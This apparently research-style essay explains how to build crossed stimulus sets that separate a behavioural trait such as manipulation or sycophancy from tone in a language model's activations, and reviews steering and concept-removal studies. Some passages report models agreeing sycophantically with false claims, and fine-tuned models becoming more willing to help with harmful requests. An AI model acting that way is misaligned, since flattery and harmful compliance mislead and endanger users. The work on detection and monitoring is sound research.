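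A researcher can still save work by using a model to reject texts that lack the act or clearly have the wrong tone before people rate the rest. The model can also rate the whole set if people rate all four versions of a random sample of families and the researcher subtracts the model's average error in each cell. Uncertainty in this correction limits the savings. If the model's error in the tone gap has a standard deviation of 0.6 across families, a sample of 30 gives the correction a standard error of 0.11, about as large as the standard error from having people rate all 60 families in the earlier example.

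It is also worth having the model under study rate the set, because its activations depend on how it processes valence, not on how people do. A set that people find balanced may be unbalanced for a model that interprets motives more favorably. The human ratings are still needed because they give "pleasant" and "wrong" a meaning independent of the model. But if the human ratings show no gap and the model's show a large one, the researcher has reason to suspect that valence remains in the direction.

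## Estimating the trait and valence effects in the model's activations

Once the ratings show that the set is balanced, the researcher runs every text through the model under study and saves the activation at the final token that all versions share. Each family provides four vectors, one per cell. The researcher averages these over families to get four cell means, then subtracts the means from one another to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of valence.

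### The balanced estimator

The cell means follow the formula m + tA + vV + tvI from above, where t is +1 for manipulation and v is +1 for a warm tone. Subtracting honesty from manipulation within each tone gives

warm manipulation - warm honesty = 2A + 2I

curt manipulation - curt honesty = 2A - 2I

V appears in neither line because the two texts in each comparison have the same tone. The average of the two lines is 2A, the trait effect alone, and half their difference is 2I. A researcher who wrote only the warm versions would also remove V but would get 2A + 2I, which describes manipulation in warm speech and may not apply elsewhere.

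For valence, the researcher subtracts curt from warm within each level of the trait:

warm manipulation - curt manipulation = 2V + 2I

warm honesty - curt honesty = 2V - 2I

The average is 2V. Computing all three effects for each family before averaging over families is convenient because whatever the four versions share, such as Dana's name and the garden store, cancels within the family.

In the earlier example of two unrelated traits, with A1 = (1, 0, 0), A2 = (0, 1, 0) and V = (0, 0, 3), the uncrossed contrast gave a spurious cosine of 0.90. The balanced estimator gives (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), whose cosine is 0.

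### How much a leak distorts the result

This cancellation requires manipulative and honest texts to be equally warm. If a share λ of the tone gap leaks into the trait contrast, the estimator gives 2A - 2λV. The table shows the first trait's direction at four values of λ, and its cosine with the second trait's direction. The last two columns show how well the direction would work as a detector on new texts with perfectly balanced tone.

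| Share of tone gap that leaks | Direction | Cosine with second trait | Manipulative minus honest | Curt minus warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (uncrossed contrast) | (2, 0, -6) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 5.69 |
| A third | (2, 0, -2) | 0.50 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| A tenth | (2, 0, -0.6) | 0.08 | 1.92 | 1.72 |
| None | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

If V is r times as long as A, the spurious cosine is λ²r² / (1 + λ²r²), which shrinks quickly as the leak gets smaller. The ratio of the last column to the one before it is λr², which shrinks more slowly. With a leak of a tenth, the two trait directions correctly look almost unrelated, but a curt text still outscores a warm one by nearly as much as a manipulative text outscores an honest one.

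The rating margin of a tenth of the tone gap is therefore adequate for comparing traits but too loose for building a monitor. To keep the tone effect at a tenth of the trait effect in this example, the leak would have to be about 1% of the tone gap. Showing a leak that small with ratings would take more than 6,000 families, so measuring the tone effect in the activations is better.

### Cells of unequal size

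A filter can also unbalance the set by keeping more texts in some cells than in others. Suppose it leaves 40 curt and 10 warm manipulative texts, against 10 curt and 40 warm honest ones. Averaging the manipulative texts gives m + A - 0.6V - 0.6I, and averaging the honest ones gives m - A + 0.6V - 0.6I. The difference is 2A - 1.2V, which keeps 60% of the tone gap even if every text is worded perfectly. In the three-dimensional example, two traits with this imbalance would have a spurious cosine of 0.76.

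Averaging each cell first and then weighting the four cells equally removes the problem and restores 2A. It also increases random error, because the 10 texts in a small cell count as much as the 40 in a large one. If all texts are equally noisy, the standard error is 25% larger than with 25 texts in each cell, and the same as with 64 texts divided evenly among the cells.

Weighting the cells equally cannot correct for differences in their scenes. If the filter mostly removed warm-toned examples of manipulation set in workplaces, the cells would differ in subject as well as tone. Families with all four versions give every cell the same number of examples and the same scenes, so dropping incomplete families is usually better than reweighting them.

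### Projecting families that the direction has not seen

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction computed from two groups of texts will separate those groups even if they differ only by chance. The researcher should therefore compute the direction from some of the families and project the held-out families onto it, repeating this with different splits until every family has been held out.

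Suppose the projections for Dana's request are 1.4 for warm manipulation, 1.8 for curt manipulation, -0.9 for warm honesty and -0.7 for curt honesty. The trait difference is 2.3 in the warm versions and 2.5 in the curt ones, so the family's trait effect is 2.4 and its interaction is -0.1. The tone difference, warm minus curt, is -0.4 for manipulation and -0.2 for honesty, so the tone effect is -0.3. Averaging each effect over families and dividing by the standard error of that average gives the same test as a two-way analysis of variance with family as a grouping factor. If the tone effect averages -0.3 over 60 families with a standard deviation of 0.8, it is about three standard errors from zero.

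When the trait effect disappears in new families, the direction has captured incidental features of the scenes it came from. A large interaction means that the projection separates manipulation from honesty better in one tone. The model may represent the trait differently in that tone, or the texts written in it may be more extreme.

A large tone effect is harder to interpret because it can come from either a leak or an overlap between A and V in the model. If A and V are not at right angles, any movement along V has a component along A, so the effect appears even in a perfectly balanced set. To tell the two causes apart, one can recompute the direction from the families with the smallest tone gaps, using ratings that played no part in choosing them. The effect should shrink if it comes from a leak and remain if it comes from a real overlap.

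### Learning in one tone and testing in the other

A stricter test is to learn the direction from warm versions only and use it to classify curt ones, then do the reverse. Neuroscientists call this cross-condition generalization. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied the test to a game in which models saw nonsense words such as "baf", answered left or right, and received a reward. From time to time, a hidden rule reversed all the correct answers.

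Zeng and Wang tested whether a simple classifier could identify from the activations which rule was in force. Averaged over layers, its accuracy was 75.0% in the ordinary test but only 59.1% in conditions it was not trained on. Guessing would give 50%. Much of what the classifier used was therefore tied to particular words, responses or rewards.

For a crossed set, the researcher should report both the AUROC and the accuracy at the original cutoff, because accuracy can fall to chance while the AUROC stays high. With the direction that has a leak of a tenth, (2, 0, -0.6), warm manipulation projects to 0.10 and warm honesty to -1.82, so the cutoff halfway between them is -0.86. Curt manipulation projects to 1.82 and curt honesty to -0.10, both above the cutoff. The classifier therefore labels every curt text manipulative and is right half the time, although the AUROC for the curt texts is still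 1. This pattern means that tone shifts all the projections together, because of either a leak or a real overlap. If the AUROC also drops to about 0.5, the direction learned from warm texts does not separate manipulation from honesty in curt ones.

Transfer can also work better one way than the other. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained probes to detect emotion, some on texts full of emotional keywords and others on clinical vignettes without them. The vignette probes transferred better to the keyword texts than the keyword probes did to the vignettes, by about 11 percentage points in the smallest Llama model and 1.5 to 3.6 points in larger ones. The keyword probes apparently depended on words that the vignettes lacked. Similarly, a direction that transfers well from curt to warm but poorly from warm to curt suggests that the warm versions contain an extra clue to the trait, such as a word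 the generator used only in warm manipulation.

A leak can still produce a high AUROC for transfer both ways between the tones. If manipulative texts are nastier than honest ones in both tones, a direction that measures only nastiness will separate them in both.

### The cosine between the warm and curt directions

The two within-tone differences, 2A + 2I and 2A - 2I, are themselves concept directions, and their cosine shows how similar the trait is in the two tones. Zeng and Wang call the corresponding measure a parallelism score. If A and I are at right angles, the cosine is

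(|A|² - |I|²) / (|A|² + |I|²)

The cosine between the two directions is 1 without an interaction, 0.6 when the interaction I is half as long as the trait effect A, and 0 when they are equally long. A negative cosine means that the interaction is larger than the trait effect, so the average of the two directions does not describe either tone well.

Random error makes the cosine between the warm and curt directions too small. If the error in each estimate is as long as the true difference, two estimates of the same direction will have a cosine of only about 0.5. To estimate the highest cosine that this error allows, the researcher splits the families in half at random and computes the warm and curt directions in each half. Suppose the two warm directions have a cosine of 0.60, the two curt ones 0.54, and a warm direction from one half and a curt one from the other 0.51. The ceiling is √(0.60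 × 0.54) = 0.57, so the corrected cosine is 0.51/0.57 = 0.90, and the two directions are largely the same.

The warm and curt directions in this comparison should come from different families. Within a family, both tones contain the same trait sentence, so the difference between "loyal" and "senior" appears in both directions and makes them look more alike. A leak of the tone gap also makes them look more alike. In the example with V three times as long as A, an interaction as long as A should give a cosine of 0, but a leak of a third of the tone gap raises it to 0.33.

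The cosine also depends on the layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in early layers and below 0.2 in middle ones. The pattern held in every dataset and model they examined. Measuring only an early layer would suggest that the model does not distinguish deference from honest agreement. Researchers should therefore report the cosine at every layer. If they need a single layer for later tests, they should choose it without looking at the test families.

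### Intervals from resampling whole families

Sixty families contain 240 texts but only 60 independent scenes. To calculate a 95% interval for the effect, a program draws 60 families at random with replacement, takes all four versions of each, and recomputes the effect. It repeats this several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Families that share distinctive phrases should be drawn together because they aren't fully independent. For the same reason, Zeng and Wang shuffled whole sessions of their game in their significance tests instead of single trials.

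Resampling single texts makes the interval half as wide as it should be if the scenes differ mainly in how strongly they show the trait. The interval will be too wide if the scenes differ mainly in subject, because the subject no longer cancels within each family.

Intervals for cosines need an extra correction because each resampled direction contains the random error of the original plus new error of about the same size, which lowers the cosine. For example, if random error reduces the estimated cosine between two identical directions from 1 to 0.67, the resampled cosines will center on about 0.50, and the interval may not contain the estimate. The researcher can move the interval up by the difference between the estimate and the resampled average, or report intervals only for projections onto a fixed direction, which do not have this problem.

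If the interval for the trait effect includes zero, the set is too small or the trait too weak to measure. The direction can be called insensitive to tone only if the whole interval for the tone effect falls within a chosen margin around zero, as with the ratings, and not merely if the interval includes zero.

### Steering the trait without changing the tone

The tests so far measure what a researcher can read from the activations, while steering tests whether the model uses the manipulation direction when it writes. If that direction separates manipulation from valence, moving the activations along it should produce more appeals to loyalty and leave the rated tone within the margin.

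The prompt should have no valence of its own. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used only "Write one sentence." when steering toward emotions, because an emotional prompt would add its valence to that of the steering. Manipulation requires a request, so a suitable prompt might be "Write a message asking a coworker to swap shifts." Berg and Kaiser had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate their steered passages from -3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive) to confirm that valence had changed. The same scale can also show that valence has not changed, provided that people rate a sample too.

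If steering makes the text both more manipulative and less pleasant, the direction may contain valence. But the model may also have learned to associate manipulation with nastiness, so that its tone becomes unpleasant once it starts to manipulate. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher can add just enough steering toward warmth, along the V from the same set, to bring the tone back to normal. If the appeals to loyalty remain, the direction contains more than valence. If the original steering changed only the tone, the direction is mostly valence. If it changed nothing, the model may not use the direction at that layer, or the steering may have been too weak.

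Scores for other traits can serve as controls. *PERSONA* steered a model toward "nervous", which raised its nervousness score by 83.8 points and its carelessness score by 15.4. The paper treats the smaller increase as evidence of well-targeted steering. However, both traits are unfavorable, so a small amount of valence in the steering direction could explain the increase in carelessness. Scoring an unrelated favorable trait would help test this, since valence should lower that score.

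Side effects do not always follow valence, though. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models on examples of cooperation. On average, the models became less agreeable, more punitive and more willing to help with harmful requests.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) gives an example of a failed steering test. In separate conversations, a user told Llama-3-8B-Instruct opposite sides of an issue, such as that the Earth is flat and that it is round. Buchan computed a direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, then steered toward disagreement. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with correct factual statements also fell, by 14%, although the model had agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often before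 steering. The training contrast had varied agreement without separating deference from accuracy, so the direction contained both.

The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different regions, overlapping only about half as much as random halves of the data did, but the steering direction projected equally onto both. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable from activations even when researchers can't control it through them. The sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs, so part of the separation may reflect subject matter.

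Successful steering does not identify a unique direction. Braun compared steering vectors from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Steering is therefore best used as the last test, after the other tests have supported the direction.

### Removing valence afterwards

Crossing trait and valence takes hundreds of carefully matched texts. It takes less work to compute a trait direction from ordinary examples, estimate a valence direction separately, and subtract the part of the trait direction that lies along the valence direction. The resulting trait direction is orthogonal to the valence direction.

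The approach fails if the trait itself overlaps with valence. Suppose the trait effect is A = (1, 0.5) and valence lies along the second axis, with V = (0, 3). An uncrossed contrast gives 2A - 2V = (2, -5), and removing the second coordinate leaves (2, 0). A crossed set recovers the true effect, 2A = (2, 1). Removing the coordinate deletes the valence that came from the stimuli, but it also deletes a real part of the trait, 20% of its squared length. The result is (2, 0) whatever the second coordinate was, so it cannot show whether the deleted part belonged to the trait. Two traits with the effects (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5) have a true cosine of 0.20, but removing the third axis makes them appear unrelated.

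Removing a valence axis can also leave some valence behind. Researchers often estimate the axis from material other than their own texts, as Lu and colleagues did with 80 single words that the model had to classify. Suppose such an axis has a cosine of 0.9 with the tone effect in the researcher's own texts. In the earlier example of two unrelated traits, subtracting it from the uncrossed directions lowers their spurious cosine only from 0.90 to 0.63.

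A researcher who wants a monitor whose score ignores tone should remove valence, using the V that the crossed set provides. With A = (1, 0.5), the balanced direction separates manipulative from honest texts by 2.24, but it also separates warm from curt ones by 2.68. Removing the second axis eliminates the tone gap and leaves a trait gap of 2.00. Valence should not be removed when the goal is to describe how the model represents the trait or how the trait relates to other traits.

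More advanced removal methods still depend on how the data vary. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, note that many projections can make a concept undetectable to any linear classifier. LEACE, a common method, uses the projection that changes the activations least. Their method, SPLICE, also preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label, such as a person's profession when the concept to remove is gender.

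With valence as the concept and the trait as the second label, SPLICE would turn V into zero and leave A = (1, 0.5) unchanged. This requires the two covariances to point in different directions. In an uncrossed contrast, every manipulative text is hostile and every honest one is warm, so the labels are exact opposites, as are the covariances, and no projection can delete one covariance and keep the other. In a balanced crossed set, the covariances are A and V, so the method can work. Even then, it does not recover lost information. Holsteg and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after any projection that deletes the same directions.

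### What happened when researchers forced personality traits apart

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, tried orthogonalization on the Big Five, the five traits in a standard personality model. They computed each trait's direction from texts labeled high or low in that trait. The directions for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness had positive cosines with one another, from 0.04 to 0.68. Neuroticism had negative cosines with all four, from -0.41 to -0.55. Valence would produce this pattern of signs, since neuroticism is the only one of the five traits whose high end sounds bad.

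When Bhandari and colleagues made all five directions strictly orthogonal, they saw a "substantial drop in steering efficacy", but give no figure. They then orthogonalized only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. They think the traits share meaning that the model needs for coherent text, and that removing it pushes the activations into regions the model does not normally use.

That would be the trait loss from the example above, but the scoring allows another explanation. The language model that judged the steered text was told to count "positive affect" as a sign of extraversion and "negative affect" as a sign of neuroticism. Removing valence would lower the scores even if the rest of each trait survived. Subtracting a shared part also shortens a vector, and a shorter vector steers less. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) controls for this by rescaling its vectors to matching lengths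 after removing what they share.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) had better results in a second study, *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, where they tried to make Llama 2-7B-Chat warm without making it sycophantic. They changed the coordinates of the space so that the warmth and sycophancy directions each had their own axis, then set each coordinate to a target value, rather than deleting the overlap between the directions. The table shows how often the model preferred the sycophantic answer and the warm answer in multiple-choice tests.

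| Steering | Sycophantic answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, ordinary method | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Less sycophancy and more warmth, new coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The new coordinates recovered some of the lost warmth without increasing sycophancy, but warmth remained well below its starting level. The partial recovery is consistent with the Big Five result, because the method keeps both original directions intact. When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted the training examples, the region for warm text without sycophancy was nearly empty, even in the new coordinates. That region is one of the four cells of a crossed set, and changing coordinates cannot add the missing examples.

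### When the shared part is not valence

Directions for many traits can also overlap for a reason unrelated to good and bad. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on a different trait from an earlier set, and measured the shift in each copy's average activation from the original model's on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between the 24 directions were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, and one shared axis accounted for 52% of each direction's length. If two directions were otherwise unrelated, that axis alone would give them a cosine of 0.52², or 0.27.

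Valence is a poor explanation for the shared axis, because the traits included both desirable and undesirable ones. A shared valence component would have pushed the two kinds apart and given some pairs negative cosines. Hunter and colleagues call the shared part drift, a change that occurs whatever trait the training targets. They also fine-tuned newer models on neutral data, and the resulting shifts in behavior correlated at 0.46 with the average side effects of trait training. One of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, drifted toward the behavior of its base version, as if fine-tuning had undone part of its earlier training. Undoing earlier training cannot explain the shared axis in the activations, because the copies measured there started from a base model. Those copies may have learned to write in the style of the training answers.

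Contrary to expectation, traits that behaved as opposites were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs after the shared axis was projected out (p = 0.68). A researcher who assumed the axis was valence would have been wrong, and by removing it might also have removed part of the traits.

These directions included the drift because each compared a trained model with an untrained one. If A is the trait's effect and S is the drift, training a model to show the trait shifts it by A + S, and training another copy to show the absence of the trait shifts it by -A + S, provided the drift is the same in both. Subtracting the second shift from the first leaves 2A, even if S is unknown.

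## What studies with crossed stimuli have found

Researchers have crossed morality with grammar, and agreement with correctness. Nobody seems to have crossed manipulation or deception with tone and then measured activations, so published studies test only parts of the problem. The study of morality and grammar is the most complete because it includes human ratings, model ratings, projections and an intervention for the same sentences.

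### Good deeds in bad grammar

For *Value Entanglement*, researchers wrote 17 sentences, each describing an action. Seven describe good deeds, such as donating a kidney to a stranger; seven describe bad ones, such as selling fake cancer medicine; and three describe neutral actions, such as taking the elevator. Each sentence has four versions, which contain zero, one, two to three, and four or more grammatical errors. In the version with the most errors, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" becomes "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes."

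A second set of 68 sentences combines the same actions with a background object whose price is irrelevant to the action. For example, the kidney donor notices that the nurse is wearing a $25 Casio watch in one version and a Patek Philippe in another.

Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the first set from -10 to +10, one group for morality and the other for grammar, so no one's moral judgment of a sentence could affect their grammar rating. The paper reports an average of 41 ratings per sentence, although 67 people who each rated half the sentences would supply only about 34. The correlation between the moral and grammar ratings was 0.05. Between the best and worst versions of the kidney sentence, the grammar rating fell from 8.88 to -7.00, while the moral rating fell only from 9.05 to 8.66. For the second set, the team used retail prices and collected no new moral ratings, assuming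 that a watch does not change what people think of a kidney donation.

The team then asked 34 language models for the same ratings. If a model distinguished the kinds of value as people do, its grammar and price ratings would barely correlate with morality. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and real prices |
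|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.07 | 0.96 | -0.03 | 0.92 |
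| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

In one case, Qwen 2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of -3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with retirement savings, which contains an error as printed ("my retirement saving").

Morality affected the models' ratings of grammar and price, but the reverse effect was very small. The models' moral ratings correlated at 0.91 or more with human moral ratings and at no more than 0.09 with grammar. A cosine between two directions could not show this asymmetry, because it is the same in either order.

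In six models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B, the effect of morality on grammar ratings also depended on the number of errors, possibly because sentences with many errors already score near the bottom of the scale, so morality can't lower their ratings much further.

The price results are harder to interpret because the task was difficult. The scale ran from near $0 to over $1 million, so a $25 watch and a $7,500 watch both belong near the bottom. The task also requires information about what a Seiko Presage costs. A model that lacks it may rely on the sentence's general impression, which is mostly moral. That is still a failure to separate the two kinds of value, but it may reflect how models respond when they lack information more than how they represent price.

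### Which models kept the values apart

The table seems to only partly support the researchers' description of the confusion over grammar as largely a problem of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. GPT-3.5 is closed and had one of the highest correlations, while the open-weight gpt-oss-120B had almost none. Kimi K2.5, also open-weight, correlated at 0.08 for grammar and 0.04 for price. The confusion also had almost no correlation with the number of parameters (0.03 for grammar and -0.08 for price). Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that something in their training is responsible.

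Qwen3 32B separated morality from grammar about as well as people do, but its price ratings still followed morality. Crossing morality only with grammar would not have revealed this.

The closed chat models' good ratings do not show that their activations are equally well separated, and outsiders cannot inspect those activations to check. The team did test an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector. Its grammar scores correlated at 0.68 with morality and only 0.14 with human grammar ratings. But this model is a different system from OpenAI's chat models.

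### Whether rare sentences explain the result

If wrongdoing and bad grammar are both rare in training data, a model that gives lower ratings to anything unusual would seem to confuse the two. To test this, the researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the lower the probability a model assigns to a text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, perplexity correlated at -0.589 with the grammar ratings but only at -0.149 with the moral ratings.

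They then calculated the correlation between the moral and grammar ratings with log perplexity held constant. The paper prints it as 0.0491 with p < 0.001, which is impossible for 68 sentences. The intended figure is probably 0.491, because the paper's other correlations imply about 0.47. The team also chose rewritten sentences whose perplexity was similar at every level of grammar, and the correlation among these was 0.40. Rarity therefore explains little of the effect.

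### Moral content in a grammar direction

The team computed three directions inside the models, each as a difference in means. The moral direction came from 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones, the grammar direction from correct and incorrect sentences such as "She has completed her homework" and "She have completed her homework," and the price direction from expensive and cheap objects. They then projected the crossed sentences onto each direction.

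In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between the moral and grammar projections reached 0.75 at layer 21. At that layer, morality accounted for more of the variation along the supposed grammar direction than the number of errors did. But the team picked the layer because the correlation was highest there, and two layers earlier the number of errors accounted for more. The appendix also prints the correct and incorrect grammar examples under each other's headings. If the labels were also swapped in the experiment, the sign of the correlation is reversed.

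For Gemma 2 9B, the paper's tables conflict. At layer 20, one table shows a strong effect of errors on the grammar projection (F = 46.1) and another shows none (F = 0.7). Both show a strong effect of morality, so there is better evidence that the grammar direction carries moral content than that it tracks grammar.

These directions came from uncrossed texts. The grammar sentences are all about shopping and soccer, so they don't differ in morality, and moral differences between them cannot have affected the grammar direction. The overlap must come from the model, or from some feature that bad deeds and bad grammar share. This makes the grammar result more informative than an ordinary cosine between two trait directions.

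The price direction's correlation with the moral directions changed sign between early and middle layers. In early layers, their projections correlated positively, from 0.25 to 0.37 in three models. In middle layers the correlations were negative, reaching -0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A single dimension of goodness, such as the Valence-Assent Axis, would not predict this reversal if high prices count as good. Another possible explanation is that the price and moral directions both respond to large machines, with opposite signs. The expensive examples include a superyacht and a Gulfstream jet, and the bad deeds include setting off a nuclear device and hacking a missile defense system, while the good deeds are mostly personal rescues.

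### Reversing the moral component

The team next tested whether the moral direction affects the ratings. The usual method, called ablation, removes the part of each activation that lies along a direction. This did not work reliably, so the researchers subtracted twice that part:

new activation = old activation - 2(d · old activation)d

where d is the moral direction scaled to length 1. If the old projection was 3, the new one is 3 - 6 = -3. The paper calls this double ablation, but it reverses the moral component instead of removing it.

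As expected, reversal damaged moral judgment, lowering the correlation between Qwen 2.5 7B's ratings and human ratings on a separate set of moral scenarios from 0.92 to 0.68. But grammar ratings moved closer to human ones when the team intervened in middle layers, and the correlation between price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of animal size, state temperatures and wet weather showed no consistent change. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed the same pattern.

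The experiment shows that moral information interferes with the other ratings, which correlations alone could not establish. The researchers also conclude that removing moral information repairs those judgments, but reversal supports a weaker claim. Suppose a model's grammar rating is G + 0.6M, where G is grammar, M is morality, and the two are independent with equal variance. The rating then correlates with grammar at 0.86. If all of M's influence passed through the reversed direction, the new rating would be G - 0.6M, and the correlation would still be 0.86. If half of it did, the new rating would be G + 0.3M - 0.3M = G, and the correlation would be perfect. In this simple model, an improvement means that part of the moral influence passes through the direction and part bypasses it.

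The projections were similarly correlated in versions of the three models without chat training, so the overlap does not depend on that training. The researchers suspect that the overlap comes from ordinary language, in which people call deeds, sentences and watches "good".

For someone studying manipulation, the main lesson is that sentences people find balanced may not be balanced for a model, as was the case for many models in this study. However, the study crossed one kind of value with another, and neither good grammar nor a high price is a behavioral trait. It shows that moral valence can enter a direction meant to represent something else, but it doesn't measure how much moral valence a manipulation direction contains.

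### Agreement crossed with correctness

The study of sycophancy by Vennemeyer and colleagues is closer to the problem because it deals with behavior. They combined two factors, whether the model agrees with the user and whether its answer is correct:

| | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

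They also varied whether the reply praised the user. The material included arithmetic problems and eight sets of factual claims, such as claims about which country a city is in. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions the model could reliably answer on its own. It had to answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and assign the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next best one.

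In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30 onward. The praise direction stayed nearly orthogonal to both, with cosines below 0.2 in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

A little algebra shows what the fall from 0.99 to 0.07 can mean. Let A be the effect of agreeing, C the effect of a correct answer, and I their interaction. If the four cells are equally large and each direction compares one cell with the other three, the directions are proportional to

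sycophantic agreement: A - C - I

genuine agreement: A + C + I

If A is orthogonal to C + I, then C + I is about 7% as long as A when the cosine is 0.99 and about 93% as long when it is 0.07. The user is right when the model agrees and is correct, or disagrees and is incorrect, so the interaction I is the effect of the user's claim being true.

The separation could therefore arise in a model that represents whether the two statements are true but does not represent deference. Vennemeyer and colleagues interpret this separation as a latent distinction between the two kinds of agreement. The activations do distinguish them, but the difference may reflect little more than whether the model represents a statement such as 18 - 12 = 6 as true.

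### How selective the steering was

Steering gives better evidence on whether the model uses the directions separately. For each direction, the table shows steering's effect on the intended behavior and the larger of its effects on the other two, averaged over layers. A layer counts as selective if steering changed the intended behavior by at least three percentage points and by at least three times as much as either of the others. Side effects below one point count as one point.

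| Model | Direction | Intended change (points) | Largest side effect (points) | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
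| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

The agreement results are less selective than they look, because a single agreement mechanism could produce much the same numbers. Before steering, the models agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. The team steered toward sycophantic agreement and away from genuine agreement. A general push toward agreement would also have increased agreement with false claims and left agreement with true claims at its maximum. A general push toward disagreement would have reduced agreement with true claims and left agreement with false ones near zero. The test does rule out a direction that just makes the model answer wrongly, since that would have reduced agreement with true claims.

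A harder test avoids most of this problem. It used 2,451 items built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Steering toward sycophantic agreement raised agreement with misinformation by 2.9 percentage points and with true claims by 0.1. Steering toward genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points and with misinformation by 0.9. Both rates had room to rise, so a single agreement mechanism fits these results poorly. However, the effects are small and come from strong steering at one layer.

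In multi-turn conversations, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in to a false assumption 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. The two effects differed much less for the number of times the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 with steering toward sycophantic agreement and 0.10 with steering toward genuine agreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed each behavior's subspace and tested whether they could still detect the behavior using its direction. Detection fell to chance, but this is nearly guaranteed because the direction lies inside the removed subspace. The other behaviors stayed detectable in later layers, which is the useful result.

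### What the praise direction may contain

Praise occurs equally often with each kind of agreement, so its pleasantness cancels out of the agreement directions. The praise direction has no comparable control for pleasantness.

The praise is deliberately excessive. The user introduces themselves as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, so a question like 18-12 cannot deserve to be called "insightful." To keep the direction from depending on a few words, the praise varies in wording and grammar, and some replies without praise contain a lukewarm remark, such as "That's a passable question" or "You are not exceptional."

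Those lukewarm remarks keep the direction from simply recording that a remark is present, but they are also less pleasant than the praise:

| | Pleasant wording | Neutral or unpleasant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "You are brilliant." | Missing |
| No praise | Missing | "That's a passable question." |

The contrast therefore gives 2A + 2V, the effect of praise plus the effect of pleasant tone, as in an uncrossed set. The missing cells would contain flattery in a flat tone and a friendly remark without praise, such as "Happy to help!"

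The steering test cannot show whether the direction represents praise or only pleasantness, because it measures praise by valence. The model completed the words "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier labeled the result negative, neutral or positive. A direction that represented only pleasantness would probably make the model choose "wonderful" more often and so pass the test.

The low cosines between praise and agreement also do little to separate praise from pleasant tone. They show that the praise direction is not a direction for pleasing the user in general, but a reply like "I think 18-12 = 5" contains no pleasant words, so a direction built from such replies would have little tone valence to share with praise.

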